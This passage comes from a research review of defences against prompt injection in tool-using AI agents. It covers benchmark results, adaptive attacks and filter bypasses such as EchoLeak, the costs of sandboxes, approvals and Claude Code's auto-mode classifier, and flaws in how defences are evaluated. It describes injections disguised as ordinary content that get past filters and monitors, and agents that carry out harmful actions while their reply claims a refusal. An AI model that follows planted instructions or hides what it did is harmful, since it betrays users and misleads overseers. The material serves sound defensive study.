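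Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the rate at or below 11% for every kind of request. For many open requests, Progent and DRIFT permit only tools that read data, which prevents the agent from carrying out an attacker's entry on the to-do list, but also any of the user's own entries that require changing something.

AgentDojo has only four requests that leave the action open, which produce 24 attacked cases, so PIGuard's 54.2% is 13 successful attacks. Three of the four requests are in Slack, which is an easy environment to attack and has no fully specified requests, so some of the difference between the columns could come from the environments. Banking is the only one of the three environments with all kinds of request. The order is the same there, although Banking has just one open request.

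AgentDyn offers a better test, with 12 open requests and 114 cases. Without a defence, the adaptive attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 26.1% of cases when the request specified everything, 69.4% when it left details open and 81.6% when it left the action open. Success rates rose in the same order in both the GitHub and shopping cases.

In the daily-life environment, attacks on GPT-4o-mini without a defence succeeded more than 66% of the time for every kind of request. According to Ma and colleagues, the logs show that the agent made similar tool calls whatever the user asked, so it encountered similar amounts of injected text. This suggests that precise requests may be safer in other environments partly because the agent reads less untrusted content while carrying them out. If so, specifying every detail gives a user little protection when the agent will read the whole inbox anyway.

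### Evidence that strong models are hard to attack

Hofer and colleagues found automated attacks much less effective against a frontier model. They compared two methods on 80 AgentDojo cases. GCG surrounds the attacker's goal with 30 tokens, mostly gibberish by the end, and repeatedly replaces them, using the model's weights to choose which replacements to try. TAP has a language model write readable injections, then keeps the most promising and develops them further.

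On Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, the best version of GCG succeeded 24.1% of the time and the best version of TAP 45.2%. GCG injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B succeeded 22 to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, up to 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

This is good news for operators of closed models, but the transfer test covered only GCG. GCG's gibberish is tuned to one model's weights, so it may be less likely to work on other models than a plausible message. Hofer and colleagues did not test whether TAP's readable injections transfer from Qwen to GPT-5.

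TAP succeeded in about 5% of trials when run directly against GPT-5. The version that writes one injection for many tasks had a success rate of 4.7%, yet its "success at four" was 30%. Four trials with an average success rate of 4.7% could produce at least one success in at most 18.8% of cases (4 × 4.7%), so the 30% must count something other than four trials.

The researchers ran four searches per case and tested each resulting injection six times, which gives 24 trials per case. The two figures are compatible if a case counts as broken when any of its 24 trials succeeds. That would mean 24 of the 80 cases were broken, and injections worked in about 16% of trials on those cases (4.7 / 30). The version of TAP that knows the user's exact request broke only about 14% of cases, but its success rate on them was about twice as high.

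Different ways of counting also help explain why these results differ from Nasr and colleagues' 75% against undefended GPT-5 Mini. Nasr and colleagues count a case as broken once their search finds one successful injection in up to 800 queries. Hofer and colleagues' 5% is the success rate of finished injections over repeated trials. The models differ too, and GPT-5 often asked the user for more details before acting, which stopped many attacks.

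Obvious attempts to override the user's request often worked on Qwen3-4B but mostly failed on GPT-5. The injections that worked on GPT-5 looked like normal document content or described the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's task. AutoDojo's altered bill used the same approach against PIGuard. If stronger models already ignore obvious override attempts, a filter that detects only those attempts adds little protection.

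An attack's success also depends on the model the attacker uses. When Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5-mini instead of GPT-5 to write the injections, the success rate of the general version against GPT-5 fell from 4.7% to 0.4%. Attackers will probably gain from better models, just as agents do.

The results of Dziemian and colleagues' competition support a similar conclusion. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, the agent's final reply to the user also had to conceal the attack, so attacks that caused harm openly did not count. But participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which tool call to aim for, advantages that real attackers seldom have.

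Even Claude Opus 4.5 carried out a concealed attack in 13 of 37 scenarios. Successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of ideas. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

The researchers also reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. None of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. This agrees with Hofer and colleagues' finding that practising on a weak model is poor preparation for attacking a strong one. By contrast, the 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81% of the time on each of the other models. An attacker who develops attacks against the hardest target could therefore reuse many of them on other models.

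### Whether real attackers adapt

There is less evidence on how criminals adapt to defences than on how researchers do. Google's web scan found little sign of advanced techniques, but it searched for known patterns, so it would probably miss injections rewritten to avoid detection.

Deployed filters can fail in the way these experiments suggest. In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads email and company files. Microsoft had installed a classifier to catch injections, but Aim's researchers got past it with an email that seemed to address its human recipient and did not mention AI. If the user later asked Copilot a related question, the assistant could retrieve the email and leak internal data. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected. Because researchers carried out this bypass, it is not evidence that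 real attackers have done the same.

An attacker's chance to adapt depends heavily on access to the agent. Anyone can subscribe to a popular assistant, plant injections in their own inbox and watch how it responds. They can see far more this way than AutoDojo's attacker does, and they can refine an injection before sending the finished version to a victim. An agent that a company built for its own staff is harder to practise on, and an attacker may see only the payments or replies that leave the company.

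The attacker also faces no penalty for failed attempts in any of these experiments. In a deployed agent, if a filter blocks twenty versions of an invoice from the same sender, the operator has reason to block that sender. This would hinder an attacker who has to practise on the live system, but not one who perfected the injection on a private copy.

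## What a defence costs to run

Even a defence that withstands adaptive attackers may burden its operator more than the attacks would. It can use extra computing power and prevent the agent from finishing some tasks. Someone also has to write its policies, answer its requests for approval, and keep it working as tools, websites and models change.

Operators can often reduce one of these costs by accepting more of another. *DRIFT* (2025), which introduced the defence of that name, gives an example from AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini. When DRIFT held the agent to its initial plan, benign utility fell from 63.6% to 43.2%. Adding the model that can approve changes to the plan required extra model calls but raised utility to 58.5%. It also raised attack success from 2.1% to 5.4%, but adding a third component, which removes suspected injections from tool outputs, reduced attack success to 1.4%.

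### Model calls, tokens and delay

Model providers usually charge by the token. *DRIFT* compares the total tokens that GPT-4o-mini used on AgentDojo under seven defences, with no attacks.

| Defence | Tokens (millions) | Multiple of undefended agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 1.0 |
| Tool Filter | 0.49 | 0.6 |
| Spotlighting | 0.88 | 1.1 |
| DRIFT | 2.37 | 2.9 |
| ProtectAI | 2.58 | 3.1 |
| Progent | 2.60 | 3.2 |
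| Prompt sandwiching | 5.43 | 6.6 |
| CaMeL | 6.09 | 7.4 |

Tool Filter saves tokens because it removes most of the tools, whose descriptions the model would otherwise process at every step. The figure for prompt sandwiching is odd, since repeating a short request should add little text. The agent may have taken more steps, but the paper does not explain the figure.

If these totals cover each of AgentDojo's 97 tasks once, DRIFT added about 16,000 tokens per task and CaMeL about 54,000. At a hypothetical price of $2 per million tokens, the added tokens would cost about 3 cents per task for DRIFT and 11 cents for CaMeL.

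*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives a lower estimate for CaMeL of 2.82 times the input tokens and 2.73 times the output tokens on the median task. A median doesn't reflect how many tokens the longest runs use, so a few very long runs could account for much of the difference.

Costs can rise much further when an agent operates a whole computer. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) measured CaMeL and FIDES, a related defence from Microsoft, on 17 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work. CaMeL increased input tokens from 1.8 million to 3.0 million and output tokens from 13,000 to 456,000. Running CaMeL cost $5.40 for all 17 tasks, or 32 cents per task. Extra checks against fake content on the screen raised the total to as much as $18.37. FIDES cost $76.07, or $4.47 per task. The defended agents had up to five attempts at each task, and the undefended agent may have had fewer,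 so part of the increase could come from repeated attempts.

Delay is harder to estimate. The overhead analysis in *DRIFT* counts tokens but not time, the cost table in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* lists only tokens and prices, and the evaluation in *Progent* (2025) covers neither tokens nor time. Token counts are a poor substitute for timings because delay depends on whether the agent has to wait for each check. If a two-second check had to finish before every tool call, a task with seven tool calls would take 14 seconds longer. A customer waiting for a reply would notice the delay, but it would hardly matter for an overnight job.

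### Writing policies

A system-level defence such as FIDES can require a lot of work before it runs. FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label, which records whether an outsider could have written it, and a confidentiality label, which records who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result takes the strictest label of each kind.

In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex's agent reads two emails. Only Alex and Priya may see the first, and only Alex and Marco may see the second. Only Alex may see a reply based on both ({Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}), so the agent may not send it to Marco on its own. Ordinary software makes this check before the tool call.

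Someone has to supply the labels and rules. Microsoft has published a gateway that adds them to existing tools. For each tool, a developer must specify its output format, write a function that carries labels from its inputs to its output, and write a policy or choose a built-in one. An agent with 33 tools, the average in AgentDyn, would need about 100 of these formats, functions and policies. Microsoft does not say how long this work takes.

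An agent can be less secure if its developer forgets to label a data source. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), the company's software treats data from unlabelled sources as trusted and public. Treating that data as untrusted would be safer but would block more legitimate calls.

Coarser rules take less work. Microsoft suggests basing them on the descriptions that many tools already have. For example, an agent could always be allowed to use a tool that only reads and has no contact with the outside world, but have to ask the user about any tool marked as destructive. Progent instead has a language model write the policies. On Agent Security Bench, this reduced attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%, while policies written by hand reduced it to zero.

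### Approvals

When rules cannot determine whether an action is safe, the software can ask the user. This could happen often with FIDES, because once the agent has read untrusted data, everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops that data. If the agent read the December bill from a file that outsiders could edit, a strict policy would hold every payment for the user's approval, even if nobody had tampered with the bill.

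Progent is designed to need fewer user approvals. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows, and let P′ be an update that the auxiliary model proposes. If A(P′) ⊆ A(P), the update only removes permissions and takes effect automatically. Otherwise it is an expansion, and the user has to approve it. A theorem prover makes the comparison, so an injection cannot make it come out wrong. In the rent example, permission to submit the one-time password would be an expansion. Only 6% of the updates in *Progent*'s tests were expansions.

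The protection these requests give depends on the user. In the main tests on AgentDojo, the simulated user approved every expansion, and attack success still fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. Most of the protection must have come from limits that needed no approval. With a careful human reviewer, attack success fell to zero, but this reviewer always refused a malicious payee, which real users may not do.

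Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users for approval much more often before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. A better measure is the share of dangerous requests that users reject. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid software testers by replacing the text of one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. At 5%, users would approve 19 of every 20 dangerous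 commands and still be interrupted for all the harmless ones.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an employee with company data at stake. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users may therefore give more scrutiny to fewer, larger decisions, although they could also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

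### Replacing the user with a classifier

Anthropic's auto mode sends risky actions to a classifier instead of the user. The classifier is a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tool outputs, so text planted in a file cannot influence it directly. A separate detector scans tool outputs and adds a warning to any that appear to contain an injection.

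To save time and tokens, the classifier works in two stages. It first gives a one-word answer, and reasons at length only if that answer is to block. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%. Adding the second stage cut this to 0.4%. At that rate, about 3% of seven-step tasks would be wrongly blocked at least once if errors were independent. But the second stage also let more dangerous actions through, raising the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions, though there were only 52 of these. After a block, the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software asks the user.

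Auto mode blocked 89% of the planted commands, including 800 that testers had approved. The testers caught only six that auto mode missed, so using both would have raised the detection rate by 0.6 percentage points. Anthropic, which sells the product, ran the comparison, and the test used clearly dangerous commands. A classifier that receives no tool outputs would have much more trouble with the altered December bill. It would receive a request to pay a bill, followed by a payment to some account, and could not tell which account the original bill named.

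Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even without safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the classifier had few attacks left to block. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol better show how much an automated reviewer can help. In Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, 19.0% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.8% with automatic review. The attacks had been developed against an older Claude model, and the test left out the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions.

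Auto mode became the default on Anthropic's individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October the company announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says only that auto mode may have a small effect on tokens, cost and delay. Anthropic now pays for the classifier's tokens on its individual and team plans instead of charging customers for them.

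### When the agent asks a question

An agent may also need to ask the user for information, and the reply can carry an attack. *ASPI* (Sehwag, Shan and colleagues, 2026) removed one necessary detail, such as a recipient or date, from requests in AgentDojo, so that the agent had to ask for it. The main comparison was between injections in an ordinary tool output, with the full request given, and injections in the answer to the agent's question. The benchmark has 728 pairs of user task and attacker goal.

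| Model | Injection in tool output (%) | Injection in the answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 1.1 | 24.3 |
| o3 | 1.8 | 34.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 2.2 | 35.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.1 | 63.1 |

Attack success against Claude-Opus-4.7 stayed near zero in both conditions. The effect seems to come mainly from where the injection arrives, although Ma and colleagues attribute it to the clarification state. When Sehwag and colleagues kept the injection in a tool output and changed only whether the agent had to ask a question, attack success rose by 2 to 5 points for the Gemini models, barely changed for GPT-5.4 and Claude-Opus-4.7, and fell for DeepSeek and Qwen models.

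The large increases therefore apply only if an attacker can put text in the reply. This could happen if the reply passes through a shared chat or another agent, but it is unlikely if the user types it directly into the application. Filtering the replies reduced attack success only from 35.7% to 27.0% with Gemini-3-Flash. A reply restricted to "yes" or "no" cannot contain an injection, so operators can avoid this problem more easily for approvals than for open questions.

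### Upkeep

A defence needs further work whenever the agent gains a tool or an existing tool changes. Sandboxes restrict the files and network connections that an agent's programs can reach. Anthropic calls them safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, McKerchar, who works at the security company Sophos, makes the same point about lists of permitted internet addresses and considers this a real burden for a company with many agents. Neither source gives the number of hours this takes.

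Users can also weaken a defence over time to avoid interruptions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. A test with the default settings would not show this loss of protection. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules.

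Test results can also go out of date quickly. Trajectory Labs tested the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on 17 July 2026. By the time Anthropic published the results on 7 August, OpenAI had released a new version of its automatic reviewer. An operator who relies on such results has to treat repeated testing as part of upkeep.

### A break-even example

These costs are worth paying only if the defence prevents enough damage. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 tasks a month worth $2 each, and a defence lowers the share of tasks it completes by 18 percentage points. The lost tasks would cost 10,000 × $2 × 0.18 = $3,600 a month.

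Suppose also that attackers target one task a month and the defence reduces their success rate from 40% to 5%. The defence then prevents 0.35 successful attacks a month, or about one every three months. It pays for itself only if a successful attack costs more than $3,600 / 0.35, or about $10,300.

More generally, let N be the number of tasks, v the value of each, u the loss of utility and C all other monthly costs. Let a₀ and a₁ be the numbers of attacks on the agent without and with the defence, and r₀ and r₁ their success rates. The defence pays if the average loss L from a successful attack satisfies:

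L × (a₀r₀ − a₁r₁) > Nvu + C

The next table changes some of these inputs. All of them are invented except the token counts, which come from DRIFT and give a computing cost of about $320 a month at $2 per million tokens. Upkeep is $600, for three tools that each need two hours of work at $100 an hour.

| Case | Monthly cost | Successful attacks prevented per month | Break-even loss per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
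| Original example | $3,600 | 0.35 | $10,300 |
| With computing and upkeep | $4,520 | 0.35 | $12,900 |
| Defence used only on 1,000 payment tasks | $360 | 0.35 | $1,030 |
| 20 attacks without the defence, one with it | $3,600 | 7.95 | $450 |
| 20 attacks either way, 25% of which beat the defence | $3,600 | 3.00 | $1,200 |

An agent that only summarises newsletters would rarely cause a loss of $10,300, so its operator should probably look for a cheaper defence. An agent with access to a company's bank account could easily lose more. If a successful attack cost $50,000, the defence in the original example would prevent $17,500 of expected losses a month, almost five times its cost. An operator who could not survive one large theft might want the defence even if the average loss were below the break-even figure.

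The third case shows the saving from using a costly defence only where it is needed. If only payment tasks can cause serious harm, the other 9,000 tasks can run without it. The operator would have to remove the payment tool from those other tasks, because if an injection in one of them could reach the tool, they would need the defence too.

When attackers notice which agents are weak, a defence is worth more if it sends them elsewhere, as in the fourth case. But they may adapt to the defence instead. If they raised their success rate against it from 5% to 25% and still attacked only once a month, the break-even loss would rise to $24,000. In the last case, the greater number of attacks more than offsets the weaker protection.

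Computing costs alone can also rule out a defence. If each desktop task were worth $2, FIDES would not be worth running at the $4.47 per task it cost on OSWorld, however many attacks it stopped.

### What developers use

Commercial agents in late 2026 mostly rely on sandboxes, permission settings and monitors. McKerchar says most agent products include a sandbox but often leave it off by default. A sandbox limits what else a hijacked agent can reach, but it does not stop the agent from misusing access it needs for its work, such as permission to pay bills. Claude Code and Codex let users choose whether to run with automatic review. According to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*, Google's platform for business agents checks proposed tool calls against the user's intent and rules written in plain language.

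Meta's "Rule of Two" is a way to decide which agents need tighter limits. As McKerchar summarises it, an agent should do at most two of these three things: process untrusted inputs, access sensitive systems, and change things outside itself. The agent that pays the December bill does all three, because it reads a file that others may have written, has access to a bank account and sends money. To follow the rule, the operator could have the agent prepare the payment and leave the user to send it.

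This rule is easy to check and does not depend on recognising an injection, but it prohibits much of what people want agents to do. McKerchar says the most useful agents tend to need all three abilities. The rule also does not prevent all harm. An agent that reads email and writes summaries for its user has only two of the three abilities, but an injection could still make a summary misleading.

McKerchar also claims that no mainstream agent product has adopted CaMeL or similar designs, and names Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI. SC Media reprinted the claim unchanged. The original article was online by 12 May 2026. On 20 May, Microsoft announced FIDES as part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. FIDES shares CaMeL's main features, including the option of passing untrusted text to a separate model that has no tools.

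Microsoft and GitHub have also added FIDES to GitHub Copilot CLI, a programming agent that runs in a terminal. Users have to switch it on, and it covers only some of GitHub's tools. Microsoft describes both versions as experimental. The claim that no mainstream product has adopted such designs is therefore out of date, but these releases do not contradict McKerchar's narrower claim that CaMeL itself has no production-ready version.

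## Faults in the evaluations themselves

An operator weighing a defence's protection against its drawbacks needs reliable figures for both, but some published figures come from benchmarks with errors in them. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (October 2025), Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues built a simple defence that stopped nearly every attack on three of four public benchmarks. They then looked for errors in the benchmarks to explain why the tests were so easy to pass.

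### A simple filter with a perfect score

Their defence has two parts, which they call firewalls, each an ordinary language model with a short prompt and no special training. The Minimizer reads the user's request and a proposed tool call, and removes any private information that the tool does not need. The Sanitizer reads the request and a tool's output, and rewrites the output to leave out any text that asks for something unrelated to the request. Given the December bill, the Sanitizer should return it without the attacker's line. The Minimizer would remove little, because a payment has to include an account number and an amount.

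The table shows their main results for GPT-4o on AgentDojo, in per cent. The CaMeL figures come from earlier published work.

| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.02 | 50.01 | 57.69 |
| Minimizer | 70.01 | 50.03 | 18.15 |
| Sanitizer | 74.09 | 69.15 | 0.00 |
| Both | 58.41 | 58.59 | 0.00 |
| CaMeL | 53.60 | 54.50 | 0.00 |

The Sanitizer alone stopped every attack and reduced the agent's benign utility by about nine points. Adding the Minimizer only made the agent less useful. According to the paper's summary, security was perfect on all four benchmarks, but on Agent Security Bench 16.3% of attacks still succeeded against the Sanitizer. Many of the attacker's tools in that benchmark do things that look harmless, so the Sanitizer did not remove the requests to use them.

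The study's own numbers also seem inconsistent. An appendix gives the Sanitizer a benign utility of 67.68% in what appears to be the same test, which would make the loss 15 points instead of nine. For repeating the user's request, the main table gives a benign utility of 85.5%, the figure Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, but the appendix gives 81.5%. The main table therefore seems to compare new runs of the Sanitizer with older runs of some other defences. The older runs used fewer test cases and perhaps another version of GPT-4o.

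### Errors in the benchmarks

In some AgentDojo cases, the injection replaces text that the agent needs. In one case, it overwrites the items and amounts on a bill, so an agent that ignores the injection still cannot pay the right sum. Such cases lower utility under attack for every agent and hide differences between defences.

Some of AgentDojo's checks also fail agents that have completed the task. One Slack task asks the agent to send a summary of an article to a particular person, and the check requires that person's inbox to contain exactly one more message than before. An agent that sends the summary fails if an injection also makes it send something else to the same person. Whether this is a fault depends partly on how utility is defined, since Debenedetti and colleagues wanted utility under attack to exclude runs with harmful side effects. But the check would also fail an agent that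 split a long summary into two harmless messages.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues moved the injections so that they no longer overwrite necessary text, and rewrote the checks to look for the right content. Under one of AgentDojo's stock attacks, undefended GPT-4o's utility rose from 60.9% to 72.2%, although the agent had not changed. Its attack success rate stayed at 34%, so the errors had distorted measured utility much more than measured security.

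The corrections also change the case for the Sanitizer. On the corrected benchmark, the agent completed 72.6% of attacked tasks with it and 72.2% without it, so its benefit was almost entirely in security. When the defence was to repeat the user's request, the agent completed 79.9% of these tasks, but 22.4% of attacks succeeded.

The faults in Agent Security Bench are more serious. The benchmark lets the agent choose tools for each part of a task, then adds the attacker's tool to the selection even if the agent did not choose it. An attack counts as successful if the agent calls that tool. When the agent could choose freely from all the tools, including the attacker's, the attack success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.3%.

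The two versions test different threats, so the lower figure is not simply the correct one. The original resembles an agent whose user has already installed a malicious plug-in. The corrected version tests whether an injection can make the agent use a tool it would not otherwise use, which is closer to indirect prompt injection.

An agent can also get full marks for utility on Agent Security Bench by calling every tool it has, in any order, as Llama 70B did. According to the study, a run scores zero for utility if the agent calls the attacker's tool, even if it finishes the user's task. Yet the study's table gives undefended GPT-4o 68.75% for both utility under attack and attack success. At least 37.5% of runs must therefore have counted as successes for both the user's task and the attack, which the rule forbids, so the table may use different scoring.

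InjecAgent does not measure utility, and its attacks are dated. In 2024, adding a stock override phrase roughly doubled attack success against GPT-4. Against undefended GPT-4o, the same kind of addition lowered the success rate from 8.3% to 3.8%, perhaps because developers have trained newer models to ignore such phrases. The study recommends that researchers stop using InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench for security results and use the corrected AgentDojo instead.

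### What a saturated benchmark can still show

The researchers then attacked their own defence in three stages on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, with PromptArmor for comparison. They began with a stock injection. Where it failed, they tried seven templates that present the attacker's request as trustworthy background data, sometimes next to an obvious injection as a decoy. Where those failed too, they used a language model, given information about the defence, to revise the injection over ten rounds.

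| Defence | Stock injection | After the templates | After the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 8.0 | 72.0 | 75.5 |
| Sanitizer | 0.0 | 12.5 | 30.0 |

The figures are cumulative attack success rates in per cent. PromptArmor's published rate on AgentDojo as a whole was 0.47%, almost identical to the Sanitizer's. Under the strongest attack, their rates differed by 45 percentage points. The paper claims that this attack gets past all existing defences, but the published comparison covers only these two.

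Once a simple method reaches zero attack success, a benchmark cannot rank defences by security, because no defence can score lower. If a much more elaborate defence also reaches zero, the result does not show that its complexity achieves anything. The simple method may still be good. The Sanitizer, for example, held up far better than PromptArmor when the attacks improved. A saturated benchmark is still useful for finding defences that fail against even easy attacks, and for measuring utility if its checks are sound.

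### The same scrutiny of AgentDyn

AgentDyn has limits of its own, and they affect some of its conclusions more than others.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are weak against the latest models, so the attack success rates they measured are lower limits. Their finding that prompt sandwiching, spotlighting and PromptGuard2 give too little protection still holds, because a stronger attack could only make these defences look worse. Their favourable view of Meta SecAlign is less certain, because it depends on an attack success rate of 9.0%, and the search by Nasr and colleagues broke the same model in 96% of AgentDojo cases. Losses of benign utility do not depend on the strength of the attacks.

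The main analysis covers slightly older models, so it overstates the security benefit a defence would give an operator with a newer, more resistant model. The choice of models does not explain the over-defence, because PIGuard also cut the benign utility of the newer Claude-Sonnet-4.5 from 71.7% to 13.3%.

The system instruction to finish every task without asking for confirmation affects security as well as utility. In Hofer and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 stopped many attacks by asking the kind of question that this instruction discourages. The instruction also removes human approval from defences that can use it, such as Progent, so the results apply only to agents that work unattended.

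The benchmark has 60 tasks in three simulated settings, and Li and colleagues describe it as small and far from real-world conditions. Sixty tasks are enough to show that a defence can prevent ordinary work, but not how often it would do so in a hospital or law firm. The attack success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. With undefended GPT-4o, it was highest for tasks of about six steps and lower for shorter and longer ones.

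### Shared authors

AgentDyn, DRIFT and AutoDojo have overlapping authors, and Hao Li, Ning Zhang and Chaowei Xiao from this group also helped to build PIGuard. AutoDojo, by Ma and colleagues, also reuses AgentDyn's tasks, so its agreement with AgentDyn is not an independent check.

PIGuard and DRIFT both did badly on AgentDyn, so the overlap in authorship does not appear to have biased the results in their favour. Researchers have little reason to exaggerate the failures of their own defences, so these results are more credible than a rival's would be. ROPE's good results most need independent testing.

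Other groups, including those that developed ActGuard, RAISED and StepGuard, have since run AgentDyn. Their results are evidence about particular agents and defences, but an error in one of AgentDyn's tasks or checks would affect every run. Checking the benchmark itself, as Bhagwatkar and colleagues did with AgentDojo, would reveal more about such errors than another run.

### How much 60 tasks can show

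Undefended GPT-4o completed 32 of AgentDyn's 60 tasks when there was no attack, or 53.3%. If the tasks were a random sample from a large pool, the agent's success rate on the whole pool could be several points higher or lower. A Wilson interval gives a range of rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For a share p of n tasks, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

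GPT-4o completed 32 of 60 tasks (53.3%) without prompt sandwiching and 38 (63.3%) with it. The 95% confidence intervals are about 41% to 65% and 51% to 74%, which overlap for most of their length. The apparent gain of ten points is a difference of six tasks. If the two versions were tested on separate samples, each would need about 380 tasks to give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

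Comparing the two versions task by task is more efficient, because they attempted the same 60 tasks. McNemar's test uses only the tasks that one version completed and the other did not. If sandwiching gained six tasks and lost none, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 3% of the time. If it gained ten and lost four, chance would do so about 18% of the time. Both fit the published totals, so only the results for individual tasks can show whether the gain is likely to be real.

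A score of zero is uncertain too. When an agent completes none of n tasks, the upper limit of the 95% Wilson interval is z²/(n + z²), which for 60 tasks is 3.84/63.84, or about 6%. CaMeL's score of zero with any one model is therefore compatible with a true success rate near 6%. Scores of zero with all twelve models are stronger evidence about these 60 tasks, but they add much less evidence about tasks outside the benchmark.

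AgentDyn's results show signs of chance variation. Undefended GPT-4o completed more tasks under attack (55.5%) than with no attack (53.3%), as did Gemini 2.5 Pro (57.0% and 51.7%). Injections are unlikely to help an agent complete its tasks. The agent seems to have attempted each task only once with no attack, so a few lucky or unlucky runs could account for the differences.

The intervals also don't account for how the tasks were chosen. Li and colleagues wrote the tasks by hand to require replanning, so they are not a random sample of what users ask for, and no formula can correct for that.

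### Why 560 cases are not 560 independent tests

The 560 attacked cases provide less evidence than 560 independent tests would. They pair each task with the nine or ten attacker goals in its environment, so every task appears nine or ten times and every goal appears 20 times. If the agent cannot carry out a particular goal, it will probably fail in all 20 cases, and those failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to 20.

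Statisticians estimate the loss of information with an effective sample size. If n cases fall into groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same group, then:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If results from cases that share an attacker goal are correlated, the effective sample size falls from 560, the number of cases, towards 28, the number of attacker goals. At an assumed correlation of 0.3, it is 560 / (1 + 19 × 0.3), or about 84 cases. The 37.8% attack success rate against GPT-4o would then have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, instead of the four that 560 independent cases would give. Cases that share a user task are also related, which would widen the margin further.

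The true correlation between cases is unknown but unlikely to be zero. Attacks on undefended GPT-4o succeeded in 69.5% of daily-life cases and 18.9% of GitHub cases, a much larger gap than independent cases with the same underlying rate would produce. The precision of utility under attack depends mainly on the number of user tasks, since a task that is too hard for the agent usually stays too hard whichever injection is added.

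### Other test environments

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a much larger environment with replicas of services such as Gmail, PayPal and Slack. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests defences in "dynamic multi-step environments". *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that help run computer networks.

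| Test | Setting | Tasks without an attack | Attacked cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn | Three simulated settings | 60 | 560 |
| DTap | Over 50 simulated services in 14 domains | 2,806 | 3,876 |
| Your Agent is More Brittle | AgentDojo's Banking environment | 16 | 576 |
| NetInjectBench | Network operations with six mock tools | 50 | 80 |

In some of DTap's attacked cases, the user is the attacker. Its size greatly reduces sampling error. If its 2,806 ordinary tasks were independent, the margin of error on a utility score would be at most two percentage points. Its attacks are also stronger, because an automated attacker searched for a way to achieve each attack goal and people then reviewed the results. At least a quarter of attacks succeeded against Claude Code, the most resistant agent tested. That rate does not estimate how often an average attack would work, because the researchers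 developed the attacks to succeed against another agent.

Chen and colleagues also found that agents built with toolkits from OpenAI and Google often carried out a harmful action and then refused the request in their reply. A test based only on the reply would count this as resistance. DTap instead checks the state of the simulated service, for example whether a payment went through. But DTap mainly compares complete agents, so it provides less evidence than AgentDyn about the defences an operator might add. Xiao and Xiaogeng Liu, who both worked on DRIFT and PIGuard, also co-authored DTap.

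The study by Zhu and colleagues reuses AgentDojo's banking environment, combining its 16 tasks and nine attacker goals with four kinds of injection to make 576 cases. The best model, Qwen-2.5-14B, completed 10 of the 16 tasks, which gives a 95% interval of 39% to 82% for its completion rate. Ma and colleagues cite the study as evidence that defences fail when researchers test them again in multi-step settings, but many of those defences had already scored well on the same tasks. The difference in results must therefore come from the models, the injections or the scoring.

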